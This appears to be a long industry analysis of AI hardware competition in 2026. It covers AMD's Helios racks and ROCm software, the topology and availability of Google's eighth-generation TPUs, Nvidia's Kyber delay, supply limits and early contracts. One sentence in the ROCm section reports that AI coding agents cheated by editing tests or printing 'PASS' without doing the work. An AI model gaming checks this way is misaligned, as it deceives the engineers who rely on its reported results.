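Helios makes part of the job harder again because the MI455X has a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD has to rewrite and retest many kernels. By contrast, Nvidia's Rubin uses instructions very similar to Blackwell's. At the July launch, AMD said that PyTorch, the most common tool for building models, and the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang already ran on the MI455X. Two days later, Shan and colleagues reported that none of the public software for Helios could yet spread experts across many GPUs. Spreading experts this way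 is the main reason to want a 72-GPU domain. They expected the feature to work once AMD connected parts it had already written, but AMD had missed its target for nightly tests on the new GPU and moved the target to October.

Triton, OpenAI's programming language, removes some of this work. An engineer writes a kernel once, and Triton's compiler translates it for either company's GPU. AMD and OpenAI are using it to prepare GPT models for Helios. Engineers still have to tune the kernel for each chip, because the best way to divide a calculation depends on the chip's memory and arithmetic units. Triton also doesn't help much with exchanging data between GPUs, where AMD's software has been weakest.

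ROCm 10, which AMD released in the autumn, deals mainly with running large clusters. According to Su, it starts big groups of GPUs faster and helps long jobs recover better from faults. Its ROCm.ai tools let AI agents find slow kernels, rewrite them and check the result, which Su said cuts weeks of engineering to hours. Shan and colleagues report a more modest gain, in which one of AMD's agents made a model about 22% faster overall by rewriting one part of it. They also found that much of AMD's effort goes into stopping agents from cheating, for instance by editing the test or printing "PASS" without doing the work.

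Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, described using the company's model Claude to get its inference software running on AMD hardware over a weekend. Su later said that one engineer had got Anthropic's newest model running on MI355X racks this way and that it performed strongly. A few years ago this would probably have taken a team months.

It is still a favourable case, because Anthropic already runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips as well as other hardware, so its software depends less on CUDA than most. The test used the older GPU, and getting a model to run is much less work than making it reliable for millions of users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in AMD's success, since AMD has committed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic. The two companies are starting a multiyear engineering project to improve ROCm, which suggests that much work remains.

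AMD's engineers are short of hardware for that work. AMD was adding about 8,000 GPUs for them during 2026, but Shan and colleagues estimate that it will still have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia gives its developers. AI agents make the shortage worse because each one needs GPUs to test its code.

How much work it takes to move therefore depends on the buyer. OpenAI and Anthropic write much of their own software, run a few models at very large scale and can assign engineers to each one. For them, a few months of work is small compared with a purchase of several billion dollars. A cloud company that rents racks to hundreds of customers has to support whatever they run, and it depends much more on the public software that was unfinished in July. AMD's best chance at the high end is with the labs, especially for inference.

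## Could Google's TPUs win high-end business?

Google has for years rented out TPUs in groups far larger than 144 chips, so a buyer waiting for Kyber could already get a bigger system from Google. But TPUs at opposite ends of such a group exchange data much more slowly than two GPUs in the same Nvidia rack, which reduces the advantage of the larger size. Google announced its eighth-generation TPUs in April 2026, but in November its cloud service still listed them as "Coming soon".

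### Chips in a grid

A TPU is more specialised than a GPU. Its main part is a grid of arithmetic units that multiply matrices, or tables of numbers. Each unit passes its result to the next, so the chip rarely has to access memory mid-calculation. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* recommends the chips for models "dominated by matrix computations", which include all large language models.

Google also arranges the chips in a grid. In its usual layout, the 3D torus, each TPU has direct links to six neighbours: left and right, front and back, above and below. Every row closes into a ring, so even a chip at the edge has six neighbours. Data going to a chip farther away passes through the chips in between, rather than through switch trays as in Nvidia's racks. Each step from one chip to the next is called a hop.

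A rack of Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, holds 64 chips in a cube, four along each edge, with copper links inside. Optical fibres leave only from the faces of the cube, so a quarter of the chips' connections are optical. This is probably one reason why Google can afford optical links between racks, whereas pluggable optics made Nvidia's eight-rack prototype too expensive.

The fibres lead to Google's optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to point the light at the right machine. This saves power because the switches don't turn the light into an electrical signal and back, as ordinary equipment does, according to CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026). But the mirrors normally stay in place while a job runs, so they can't send each packet of data to a different destination, as an NVLink switch can.

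The linked racks form a pod, which has up to 9,216 chips in the Ironwood generation. Customers can rent a slice of one. Google can also use the mirrors to connect a working rack in place of a faulty one. That matters in a training job that uses the whole pod, where one failed chip can stop all the others. If each chip failed once every five years (an invented figure), the pod would lose one about every five hours. According to TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*, Google aims to keep the chips in its newest training pods doing useful work more than 97% of the time, partly by automatically routing data around broken links.

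### Pods and NVLink domains

Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* finds Ironwood's 9,216-chip pod far larger than Nvidia's "common 64 or 72 card clusters", but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the chips are connected differently. In an NVL72 rack, any two GPUs are one switch apart and a GPU can use its full bandwidth to reach any other, while in Ironwood's torus the distance between two chips depends on where they are.

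Suppose engineers spread a model's experts over a cube of 64 of Google's newest training chips, the 8t, and each chip has D terabytes to divide evenly among the others. Google says that the 8t and the 8i, its newest inference chip, both have twice the link bandwidth of the previous generation. Google Cloud puts the 8i at 19.2 terabits per second, so the 8t should have about the same. That is 2.4 terabytes per second and appears to count both directions, which leaves 1.2 each way, or 0.2 for each of the six neighbours. Each piece of data uses bandwidth on about three links on average, so the exchange takes about 2.5D seconds. In an Nvidia NVL72 rack, it would take 0.56D to 0.67D seconds, depending on which of Nvidia's published speeds is right.

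Larger groups do worse. If Google arranged 9,600 chips in a block of 20 by 20 by 24, some pairs would be 32 hops apart, and the same exchange would take about 15D seconds. The same number of GPUs could do it in roughly 5D seconds over Nvidia's slower scale-out network, if that network had no bottlenecks. Engineers therefore have good reason to keep a layer's experts within a small part of the pod.

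The grid works much better when chips only need to exchange data with their neighbours. During training, for example, the chips regularly have to add up their corrections to the model's parameters. Each chip can send a piece to the next one in its ring, which adds its own numbers and passes on the sum. Every link stays busy and no data has to travel through a chip that doesn't use it. TPUs can do this at up to 1.2 terabytes per second across thousands of chips, while GPUs in different racks have only about 0.2. (Nvidia's customers can make up much of the difference by adding up the numbers inside each rack first.)

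A pod is therefore an advantage for training very large models, but it helps much less with the exchanges between a model's experts that make a 72-GPU rack useful for inference. This is why Google gave its new inference chip a different layout.

### The eighth generation

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the two chips that Google announced on April 22. The 8t is mainly for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The 8i is for running finished models and for post-training, in which a model often generates many answers and learns from the better ones.

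| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Largest pod | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips, up to 1,024 active |
| HBM per chip | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed per chip | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Fast memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak four-bit speed per chip | 12.6 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops |
| Scale-up speed per chip, each way | About 1.2 TB/s | About 1.2 TB/s |

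Each TPU is much less powerful than its rivals. A Rubin GPU does about 35 petaflops of ordinary four-bit arithmetic and reads its memory at 22 terabytes per second, more than twice as fast as the TPU 8i. In April, Tom's Hardware concluded that the new TPUs did not close the gap with Nvidia or AMD. The TPUs use HBM3E, an older type of memory than Rubin's HBM4. This makes them slower but probably spared Google the memory trouble that delayed Nvidia.

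Google makes up for this by putting more chips in each pod. A full 8t pod reaches 121 exaflops and has more than two petabytes of HBM, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. That matches about 48 Vera Rubin NVL72 racks in arithmetic speed and about 100 in memory. An 8i pod with 1,024 active chips matches only four racks in arithmetic speed but 14 in memory, which suits long contexts, where memory often runs out first.

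Each 8t connects beyond its pod through a scale-out link of 400 gigabits per second (0.05 terabytes per second), a quarter of what a Rubin GPU gets. Google's Virgo network can link more than 134,000 of the chips. Google says its own software lets it use over a million in one training job.

### Boardfly

SemiAnalysis misspelled the Boardfly layout as "Broadfly" in its July posts. Its *AI inference glossary* has the right spelling and traces the name to dragonfly, a family of supercomputer networks.

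In Google's layout, each circuit board holds four chips, with a link between every pair. Eight boards, each linked directly to the other seven, form a group of 32 chips, which xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* equates with a rack. These links are all short enough for copper. Optical links connect each of 36 groups directly to every other, for a total of 1,152 chips. Of these, 128 are inactive at any given time and are presumably spares.

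In the worst case, data takes seven hops: three to reach the chip in its own group that has the right optical link, one to cross to the other group, and three more to reach its destination. Gupta and Mugazambi compare this with a 1,024-chip torus measuring 8 by 8 by 16, where the farthest chip is halfway round each ring, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops away. Google says Boardfly reduces delays by up to 50% for communication-heavy work.

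Fewer hops also mean that each piece of data uses less bandwidth, but the links between groups are still scarce. Each board has 16 links to other boards and uses 11 of them inside its group, which leaves five for the optical connections, or 40 for a group of 32 chips. If all the links are equally fast, each chip has between 0.2 and 0.25 terabytes per second each way for data that leaves its group, about the same as a GPU has on Nvidia's scale-out network. In bandwidth, an 8i pod is therefore more like three dozen 32-chip domains with unusually quick connections between them than a single domain of 1,024 chips.

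Groups of 32 may well be enough, since Li and colleagues found that most of the gain from spreading experts came from the first 16 or 32 GPUs. The 8i also has a new circuit for combining partial results within the chip, which Google says cuts the delay from that step to a fifth. Such delays matter most when each chip serves few users and the operator wants to answer each of them quickly.

The 8i beats Rubin Ultra on chip count, as SemiAnalysis argued, but it would also have beaten a Kyber rack that arrived on time, and even a linked pair with 288 GPUs. Nvidia's current racks already lead in bandwidth between any two chips. On either measure, a Kyber delay does little to change how the two companies compare.

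### When the new chips arrive

Google planned to offer both chips to cloud customers by the end of 2026. After November 9, Google Cloud still listed them as "Coming soon", and Ironwood was the newest generation generally available. By then Nvidia had been shipping Vera Rubin since August, and AMD's first Helios racks were running. Google's largest customers may have early access, and Google may still meet its deadline. But Seiler's suggestion that TPUs would let buyers avoid the risk of delay looks optimistic.

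Google has also published little that would let a buyer compare costs. It says the 8t does up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar as Ironwood, and the 8i up to 80% more inference per dollar. Neither figure is relative to Nvidia or AMD chips, and Google Cloud lists prices only for Ironwood and older TPUs.

On November 9 Google added two more systems, the 8i Max and the 8tx. The 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, for models with very long contexts. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* calculates that it would reach about 20 petaflops and 17 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, much closer to Rubin. The 8tx is for governments and regulated companies. According to Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, it isolates data and models from the rest of the machine while the chip processes them.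 It uses AMD's CPUs instead of Google's own, so AMD will earn something from each 8tx system Google sells.

TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max both rely on chips that Google had already designed. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026), Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, calls TPUs a business with "nearly 100 customers". *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Vahdat's distinction between a new chip, which takes years, and a new system, which combines existing chips with different networks and storage. Kyber's reported delay suggests that new systems can be slow too, and Google gave no price or date for either of its own.

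### Renting or buying

Until recently, customers could use TPUs only by renting them from Google Cloud. They choose a slice of a pod, and Google runs the building and network and handles repairs. Google now also installs TPUs in customers' own data centres. On a call with analysts in October, Google Cloud chief executive Thomas Kurian said these buyers get the hardware, system software, compilers that translate their programs for the chips, and optical networking, with "the whole thing assembled as a system" (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*).

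Kurian's list resembles Nvidia's rack business, but buyers have even less choice of supplier. Several server makers sell versions of Nvidia's rack, while Google supplies everything that makes the chips in a TPU system work together. The buyer also needs liquid cooling, as with an NVL72 rack.

Customers who don't want to buy TPUs or rent them from Google will soon be able to rent them from other companies. In May 2026 Google and the investment company Blackstone announced a new TPU cloud company, since named Crux AI. Blackstone committed $5 billion of equity and expected the first 500 megawatts of capacity in 2027, while Google agreed to supply the chips, software and services. Blackstone is the majority owner, according to Bisnow's *Blackstone Bets $5B On AI Cloud Venture With Google*, and a former Google executive runs Crux. The first 500 megawatts would be less than an eighth of the capacity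 of the Ohio site that Nvidia described in August.

Ten banks agreed to lend Crux $22 billion to buy TPUs, according to BFM Bourse's *Blackstone et Alphabet obtiennent 22 milliards de dollars pour financer Crux AI*. *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by the end of November Crux was trying to raise the loan to as much as $29 billion. The chips are part of the security, so the banks evidently expect them to keep some value, although Crux's customer contracts also back the loan.

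格隆汇's *谷歌黑石投资的CruxAI 数据中心项目延期* (2026) attributed the venture's construction delays in September to a failed project, a shortage of infrastructure and a freeze on new data centres in Texas. Crux kept its target for 2027. In early December, Meta was close to leasing about three-quarters of the planned capacity, according to Faisal's *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (2026), so much of it may already have a customer.

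Oracle (2026) announced on October 27 that it would also offer TPUs in its own cloud, making it the first hyperscaler apart from Google to do so. It plans to start in 2027 and expand over several years, but neither company has disclosed the amount, the price or which TPUs Oracle will get, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). If Crux and Oracle keep to their schedules, TPUs will become easier to get in the same year that Nvidia had planned to launch Kyber.

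Google remains a large buyer of Nvidia's racks. It offered the GB200 NVL72 to cloud customers in 2025, and in April 2026 it announced a service based on the Vera Rubin NVL72 alongside its new TPUs. Google Cloud explained that "one size doesn't fit all". Kurian rejected the idea that custom chips threaten Nvidia in an interview with Fortune (2025). He has an interest in staying on good terms with a supplier, but his point is fair. A customer who moves to Google's cloud may still run on Nvidia's GPUs, so growth at Google Cloud isn't necessarily a loss for Nvidia.

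### Moving a model to TPUs

Google's researchers mostly write models in JAX, a Python library. The XLA compiler then turns the whole model into instructions for the chips and plans how data moves between them. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, code that runs on Ironwood also runs on the eighth generation, because XLA handles the change from torus to Boardfly. A lab that already uses JAX can therefore switch TPU generations fairly easily.

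Most developers outside Google use PyTorch. It has run on TPUs for years through an adapter, but programmers often had to change their code and how they worked. In April 2026 Google released a preview of native PyTorch support, which Google Cloud now offers as TorchTPU. TorchTPU is open source and, according to the company, lets customers keep their existing code and tools.

This doesn't help with kernels written in CUDA. Engineers can often convert them for AMD's GPUs, but TPUs work so differently that engineers usually have to write new kernels in Pallas, Google's language for TPU kernels. A lab with hundreds of tuned CUDA kernels has much more to redo than a company that runs standard PyTorch models.

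The software for serving models is newer still. Both vLLM and SGLang run on TPUs, but each has one version for JAX models and another for PyTorch models, so a feature in one version may be missing from the other. In a 2026 article about tuning open models for TPUs, SemiAnalysis describes work on routing tokens to experts and on reducing padding. Padding is needed because the TPU's specialised arithmetic grid handles blocks of a fixed size. The software fills out smaller pieces with zeros, and the chip wastes time multiplying them. SemiAnalysis expected Google's software for outside customers to mature rapidly, and had more confidence in Google's testing than in AMD's. But Google's engineers were still working to make the routing and padding improvements widely available.

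Google makes the move sound easier. In ITPro's *‘TPUs just work’*, one of its managers claimed that a customer could start training at scale in a night. Google Cloud also promotes several success stories. Lightricks, which makes video software, rewrote its code in JAX and ran 40% more training steps a day, and the trading firm Citadel Securities runs some research two to four times as fast at 30% lower cost. Google chose these examples and doesn't say what hardware the customers used before, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the TPUs. Lightricks's model also has only 13 billion parameters, less than a two-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

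Anthropic is better evidence for the high end. It has trained Claude on TPUs since their fifth generation, which shows that a frontier laboratory outside Google can make them work. The effort of switching to TPUs, like that of switching to AMD, is also easier to justify for a company that large.

### Depending on a competitor

Many of the largest potential buyers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, build models that compete with Google's Gemini. A laboratory that relies on TPUs gives Google money and some idea of its plans, and depends on Google to share out the chips fairly. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*, Ben Thompson wanted to ask Kurian how Google balances its own needs against those of customers such as Anthropic. Nvidia has far less reason to favour its own models, since its main business is selling hardware to laboratories.

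Google also designs TPUs together with the people who build Gemini. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* calls them "Co-designed for Gemini, open for everyone". A rival whose models are built differently may get less out of the chips. Google has started to take more outside advice, and Vahdat says customers' requests led to both systems announced in November.

Buying a system or renting from Oracle would make a customer less dependent on Google's cloud, but the customer would still need Google for software fixes and the next generation of chips. It would also have fewer providers to switch to. A customer unhappy with one Nvidia cloud can move to Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave or many others with little change to its code. For TPUs, the choice in 2027 will be Google, Crux, Oracle and perhaps a few more.

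The TPU's specialised hardware adds to this risk because buyers expect to use a system for several years. If models change in a way that suits TPUs less well, GPUs will probably be easier to adapt, and their owner can rent them out for other work, such as scientific simulation.

A laboratory can limit all these risks by using TPUs for only part of its work, as Anthropic does. It may even save money without using any. In an earlier article on Ironwood, SemiAnalysis said that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its computing before installing any TPUs, because the threat of switching got it better terms. If so, Google can cost Nvidia money at the high end even when a laboratory buys no TPUs.

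## What could keep buyers with Nvidia?

A buyer who planned to install Kyber in late 2027 can wait for it, switch to AMD or Google, or order more of the 72-GPU Oberon racks that Nvidia already ships. Oberon is the easiest choice because most large buyers already have the buildings and trained staff for it. A buyer who switches may have to wait too, since AMD and Google depend on many of the same suppliers as Nvidia, and AMD already has more demand than it can meet.

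### The three roadmaps

The table combines the companies' announcements with outside reports. "Year only" means that the company has not said which half of the year.

| Half-year | Nvidia's announced plan | Nvidia as reported | AMD | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | Vera Rubin NVL72 ships from August | Same | First Helios racks, with a large increase planned for the fourth quarter | TPU 8t and 8i due by the end of the year |
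| First half of 2027 | More Vera Rubin NVL72 | Same | Anthropic's main Helios deployment begins | Crux and Oracle start to offer TPUs (year only) |
| Second half of 2027 | Rubin Ultra in Oberon and in Kyber NVL144 | Rubin Ultra in Oberon only | MI500 and its rack, Helios 500 (year only) | Crux and Oracle continue |
| First half of 2028 | More of both racks | More Oberon racks | Larger MI500 deliveries, if AMD repeats the Helios schedule | Oracle adds more TPUs |
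| Second half of 2028 | Feynman (year only) | Kyber NVL144 | MI600 (year only) | Oracle adds more TPUs |

The Rubin Ultra chip could be late too. Mujtaba expects it in "2027-2028" (*NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues As Per Rumors*), while Nvidia still says 2027. The timing of Google's later plans is less clear, because it announced the 8i Max and the 8tx without dates.

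New racks tend to arrive in small numbers at first, as Helios did, so most buyers would have received their Kyber racks in 2028 even without the midplane problem. AMD and Google may have an opening from late 2027 to late 2028, and most of the orders they could win are for 2028.

Power supply may further limit the opportunity for AMD and Google. Kyber depends on Nvidia's 800-volt equipment, which SemiAnalysis did not expect to ship in large volumes before 2028. (It expected 400-volt equipment to spread from 2026 as planned, according to Coinlive.) If SemiAnalysis was right, few customers could have powered many Kyber racks in 2027, so Nvidia lost fewer sales that year because of the midplane than the headlines suggested.

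Large buyers order well ahead. Amazon's August 2026 announcement covered GPUs arriving as late as mid-2028, nearly two years later. If buyers commit one to two years in advance, they will have settled most orders for late 2027 by the end of 2026 and will place most orders for late 2028 during 2027. AMD and Google therefore still have time to win the late 2028 orders.

### What Nvidia can sell in the meantime

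According to 龙, SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to fill the gap with many more Oberon racks, some with Rubin GPUs and some with Rubin Ultra. The Rubin Ultra version looks like a modest upgrade if it uses the reported two-die package, and its clearest improvement would be about a third more memory.

In the same posts, SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia's data centre compute revenue would run about 20% above Wall Street's estimates in the second half of fiscal 2027. The Next Web cited this as a sign that the delay would not loosen Nvidia's "near-term grip". That is fair, since the forecast is evidence of strong demand for Blackwell and Rubin racks now. But the forecast period ends in January 2027, well before Kyber was due, so it doesn't show whether buyers will be content with Oberon in 2028.

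Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, covers the half-year in which Kyber was due. In November the company raised its forecast for revenue growth that year from 70% to about 75%, Kerravala reports. It expected revenue of $130 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2027, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the earnings call. Adding the three quarters already reported gives about $424 billion for fiscal 2027, so 75% growth would bring fiscal 2028 to roughly $740 billion. Companies like to sound optimistic, but investors punish them for missing a forecast, so Nvidia probably wouldn't have raised this one if it expected many customers to cancel orders over Kyber.

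Oberon racks alone could bring in most of that sum. The Japanese bank Nomura expects 75,000 NVL72 racks in 2027, up from 60,000 in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). The 75,000 racks would be worth $610 billion at about $113,000 per GPU, the rough upper figure for Vera Rubin with all its extras.

Nomura had raised its 2027 estimate, which fits SemiAnalysis's prediction of more Oberon sales, but Nomura's reasons were different. Production constraints had pushed some deliveries from 2026 into 2027, and SpaceX was planning a large expansion of its computing. Oberon racks are in short supply even though Nvidia already knows how to build them, and Nomura cut its 2026 estimate for the Rubin family by 19%, to 1.63 million units.

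Nvidia's other new product for this period is the Groq 3 LPX rack, which holds 256 chips, each with 500 megabytes of very fast memory. Patel and colleagues describe how it can share a model with a rack of GPUs. The GPUs handle attention, the step that reads the KV cache, then send each token to the Groq chips, which hold the experts and send back the results. This can make answers arrive much faster, but the Groq rack can't replace Kyber. It has only 128 gigabytes of the fast memory, so a model the size of Kimi K3 would need about a dozen racks. The likely customers are services that can charge more for speed.

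Nvidia might also build a bigger domain from Oberon racks sooner than SemiAnalysis expected. According to Eastmoney's summary of the November call, co-packaged optics had entered volume production. This probably refers to scale-out switches, because Patel and colleagues did not expect optical links between GPUs in volume before Feynman. Still, experience with those switches should help Nvidia with the eight-rack NVL576.

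### A rack that buyers already know

Large buyers' technicians already know how to connect, cool and repair Oberon racks like the Vera Rubin NVL72. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) calls the NVL72 the second generation of Oberon, apparently counting the two Blackwell versions as one.

TweakTown's *NVIDIA teases next-gen Kyber rack-scale tech* describes how Kyber changes the power supply, cooling and mechanical design at once. TweakTown also expects Kyber's built-in switch blades to make maintenance easier, but technicians would first have to learn the new machine.

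An unfamiliar rack design is expensive if it takes longer to get running. If a buyer keeps a rack for five years and needs three extra months to get it running, the rack loses 5% of its working life, at the beginning, when its chips are worth the most. That could cancel a good part of the modest throughput gain that current models would get from a 144-GPU domain.

With Oberon, the layout and repair work stay much the same, but the new racks may need more power and cooling. Mujtaba mentions Rubin versions rated at 1,800 and 2,300 watts per GPU. At those ratings, the 72 GPUs alone would draw between 130 and 166 kilowatts, more than an entire GB200 rack. A hall built for the first NVL72 racks may have to hold fewer of the new ones or get more cooling.

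Customers rejected NVL72x2. Tom's Hardware attributes this to their reluctance to run two linked cabinets as one, which suggests that they highly value simple operation.

AMD may face similar problems, because its MI500 system is expected to spread 256 GPUs over three racks. AMD could place the racks side by side and leave the backs accessible, which would remove one problem. But the operator would still have to install and repair three racks as one machine, and a fault in one could interrupt work in the other two.

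Helios is also a new rack for its buyers, though by late 2027 they will have had a year of experience with it. The MI500's rack may be similar enough to Helios for some of that experience to carry over. A company that moves to AMD now could therefore find its second installation easier than its first, as Nvidia's customers did with Vera Rubin.

All this matters most to companies that equip their own data centers, such as Microsoft, Meta and CoreWeave. An AI lab that rents TPUs from Google doesn't have to power or repair racks, but it still has to move its software to TPUs.

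### Could AMD and Google supply more?

AMD and Google can take orders from Nvidia only if they can build more systems than they have already sold. The delay frees very few parts for them. Two Oberon racks need as many wafers and as much HBM as one Kyber rack that uses the same type of package. The main part Nvidia no longer has to buy is the midplane, which neither rival's system uses.

Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most advanced chips. In March, Patel and colleagues wrote that limited capacity on N3, TSMC's three-nanometre process, was capping production of AI chips and was a key reason the industry remained short of computing power. AMD is somewhat less constrained because it makes the MI455X's compute dies on TSMC's newer two-nanometre process, but it still needs N3 for other dies in the package.

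Finished dies then go through advanced packaging, which joins them to their HBM on a shared base. Rubin Ultra will use a TSMC method called CoWoS-L, according to Mujtaba, and AMD's large packages need TSMC's packaging lines too. In November Nvidia reported that it had added suppliers of packaging and of substrates, the small boards underneath the packages. That should raise output, but the added capacity helps AMD and Google only where Nvidia has not already booked it.

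Nvidia and its rivals may compete most directly for memory. Mujtaba reports that Micron and SK Hynix, two of the three main HBM makers, had yield problems with stacks of 16 memory dies, so Nvidia settled for stacks of 12 in Rubin Ultra. AMD's MI500 is supposed to use 12-die stacks of the same new type, HBM4E, and to launch at about the same time. If the memory makers can't produce enough for both, more memory for one company will mean less for the other. Google's 8t and 8i use the older HBM3E, so they don't need HBM4E, but the same few manufacturers make both types.

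The delay could help rivals a little by freeing up circuit board capacity. If Nvidia orders fewer midplanes, the makers of high-end boards will have more laminate and machine time for other customers. But Nvidia would need some of that capacity for the Groq rack, which also uses very high-quality boards, according to Patel and colleagues.

Nvidia can also avoid some of the shortages in a way its rivals can't. Samsung makes the current Groq chip on a four-nanometre process, and it needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Every Groq rack therefore adds to Nvidia's sales without taking scarce parts from its GPUs. Patel and colleagues expect this advantage to end with the later LP40, which will move to TSMC and accompany Feynman.

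### Who has reserved what

TSMC and the memory makers do not publish how much capacity each customer has reserved, so the best public guide is how much Nvidia has promised to spend. Its purchase commitments had reached $390 billion by November 2026, and Shilov puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

At the 72% to 73% gross margin Nvidia forecasts for fiscal 2028, products that sell for $740 billion would cost about $200 billion to make. The first figure, which is what Nvidia has promised to buy, is nearly twice that. It covers more than one year, since some supply agreements run to the end of the decade, and some of the money may pay for things other than chip parts. Even so, a rival that wants more packaging or HBM for 2027 is bidding against a customer that has already promised a great deal of money.

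AMD is far smaller than Nvidia, and its revenue forecast of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026 was roughly an eighth of Nvidia's for nearly the same period. On its November call, AMD acknowledged that demand exceeded supply, and Eastmoney lists wafers, substrates, HBM and packaging as the limits on its growth. AMD's inventory had risen to $11.5 billion, mainly to prepare for data centre orders.

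Lisa Su also said that AMD had obtained more supply for 2027, and the company now expects its revenue to grow by more than 80% that year. But she added that existing customers had expanded their plans for AMD's chips. Much of the extra supply therefore probably already has buyers, and a laboratory that gave up on Kyber in late 2026 would have to wait behind them.

Google has been less specific. Thomas Kurian's October comment about "extraordinary demand" for TPUs doesn't show whether Google can meet that demand. Google can also give its own Gemini models priority on new chips. Little capacity seems to be available outside Google's cloud in 2027, since Meta's planned lease would leave only about 125 megawatts of Crux's first capacity for everyone else.

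Power and buildings limit all three companies. Colette Kress told analysts that Nvidia charges customers the same prices and gives priority to those whose sites and funding are ready. AMD described shortages of electricity, data centre space and money among its largest customers. Replacing a Kyber order with AMD's Helios racks does not shorten a buyer's wait for a grid connection.

Nvidia's finances also give it some influence over buyers. It has guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' obligations and plans to concentrate its financing on land, power and buildings. AMD and Google also support customers financially, as AMD's investment in Anthropic and Google's part in Crux show, but Nvidia can do so on a larger scale than AMD. A small cloud company that gets a site with Nvidia's help will probably fill it with Nvidia's racks.

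### Why scarcity also helps rivals

A buyer who can't get enough from Nvidia has good reason to buy what AMD or Google can deliver, and rental prices suggest that many buyers are in this position. Kress said that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper GPUs, a 2022 design, at up to twice the original price, that rents for the B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch, and that Nvidia's GPUs were fully in use at every large cloud company it supplied. Kress was speaking as a seller, but these figures are hard to explain without a real shortage. Customers who will pay up to double for a four-year-old design will probably accept a few months of software work to get a new chip.

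This helps AMD and Google whether or not Kyber is late, and it makes the delay less important to their sales. If AMD can already sell every Helios rack that its partners build, more interest from disappointed Kyber customers lengthens the queue and lets AMD charge more. To supply more racks, AMD needs more wafers, packaging and memory, which it was already trying to get before July.

The delay could matter more in 2028, if suppliers catch up with demand and buyers can choose freely again. An MI500 system with 256 GPUs would then compete with Oberon on its merits until Kyber arrived. But Nvidia could also compete on price. For now it seems to be raising prices instead, since Shilov reports that rising costs led it to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028.

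Nvidia could keep buyers by cutting prices. With a gross margin of 72%, it could cut them by 23%, enough to cancel AMD's claimed lead in tokens per dollar, and still keep a margin of about 64%. AMD forecast a margin of about 55% across all its products for the fourth quarter, so a price war would be much harder for it to afford. Nvidia said in November that it was confident in its prices but might adjust them if competition required it.

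## What do contracts and sales show so far?

AMD had signed most of its known high-end business before SemiAnalysis reported the Kyber delay. Contracts from October 2025 and February 2026 account for 12 of the 14 gigawatts in its deals with published sizes. Google had also signed its largest known TPU customer by then. Sales have risen quickly at all three companies since July, but those sales come from systems that compete with Nvidia's Oberon racks, so they show little about Kyber.

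### Contracts before July 6, 2026

Companies usually give the size of these deals in gigawatts, the power that the finished installation will draw. Nvidia's plans for its Ohio site imply about 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt.

| Date | Customer | Supplier | Size | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | AMD | 6 GW | First gigawatt from the second half of 2026 |
| October 2025 | Oracle | AMD | 50,000 GPUs at first | From the third quarter of 2026, with more in 2027 and later |
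| October 2025 | Anthropic | Google | Up to 1 million TPUs, well over 1 GW | 2026 |
| February 2026 | Meta | AMD | Up to 6 GW | First gigawatt from the second half of 2026 |
| February 2026 | Meta | Google | TPU rental, reportedly worth billions of dollars | Several years |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Google and Broadcom | Several gigawatts of TPUs | From 2027 |
| May 2026 | Crux AI | Google | 500 MW of TPUs at first | 2027 |

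The OpenAI agreement covers several generations of AMD's GPUs, and AMD expected it to bring in "tens of billions of dollars in revenue". Meta's agreement, which AMD announced in similar terms, starts with the custom MI450 described earlier. AMD's first order from Oracle is much smaller, at 50,000 GPUs, which would fill almost 700 Helios racks and draw roughly 0.14 gigawatts.

The gigawatt figures in the table can overlap. OpenAI and Meta can count GPUs that other companies buy on their behalf, so if Oracle installs AMD racks for OpenAI, the same chips may be counted in both companies' deals.

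Much of the high end was therefore already open to AMD and Google. OpenAI and Meta had big contracts with AMD, Anthropic and Meta had them with Google, and Google ran Gemini on its own chips. The other two of the six laboratories and hyperscalers named at the start were Microsoft, which had skipped two generations of AMD's GPUs, and Amazon, which has its own Trainium chips. All six still bought or rented Nvidia GPUs, so the contracts with AMD and Google supplemented Nvidia's supply rather than replacing it.

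### AMD's share warrants

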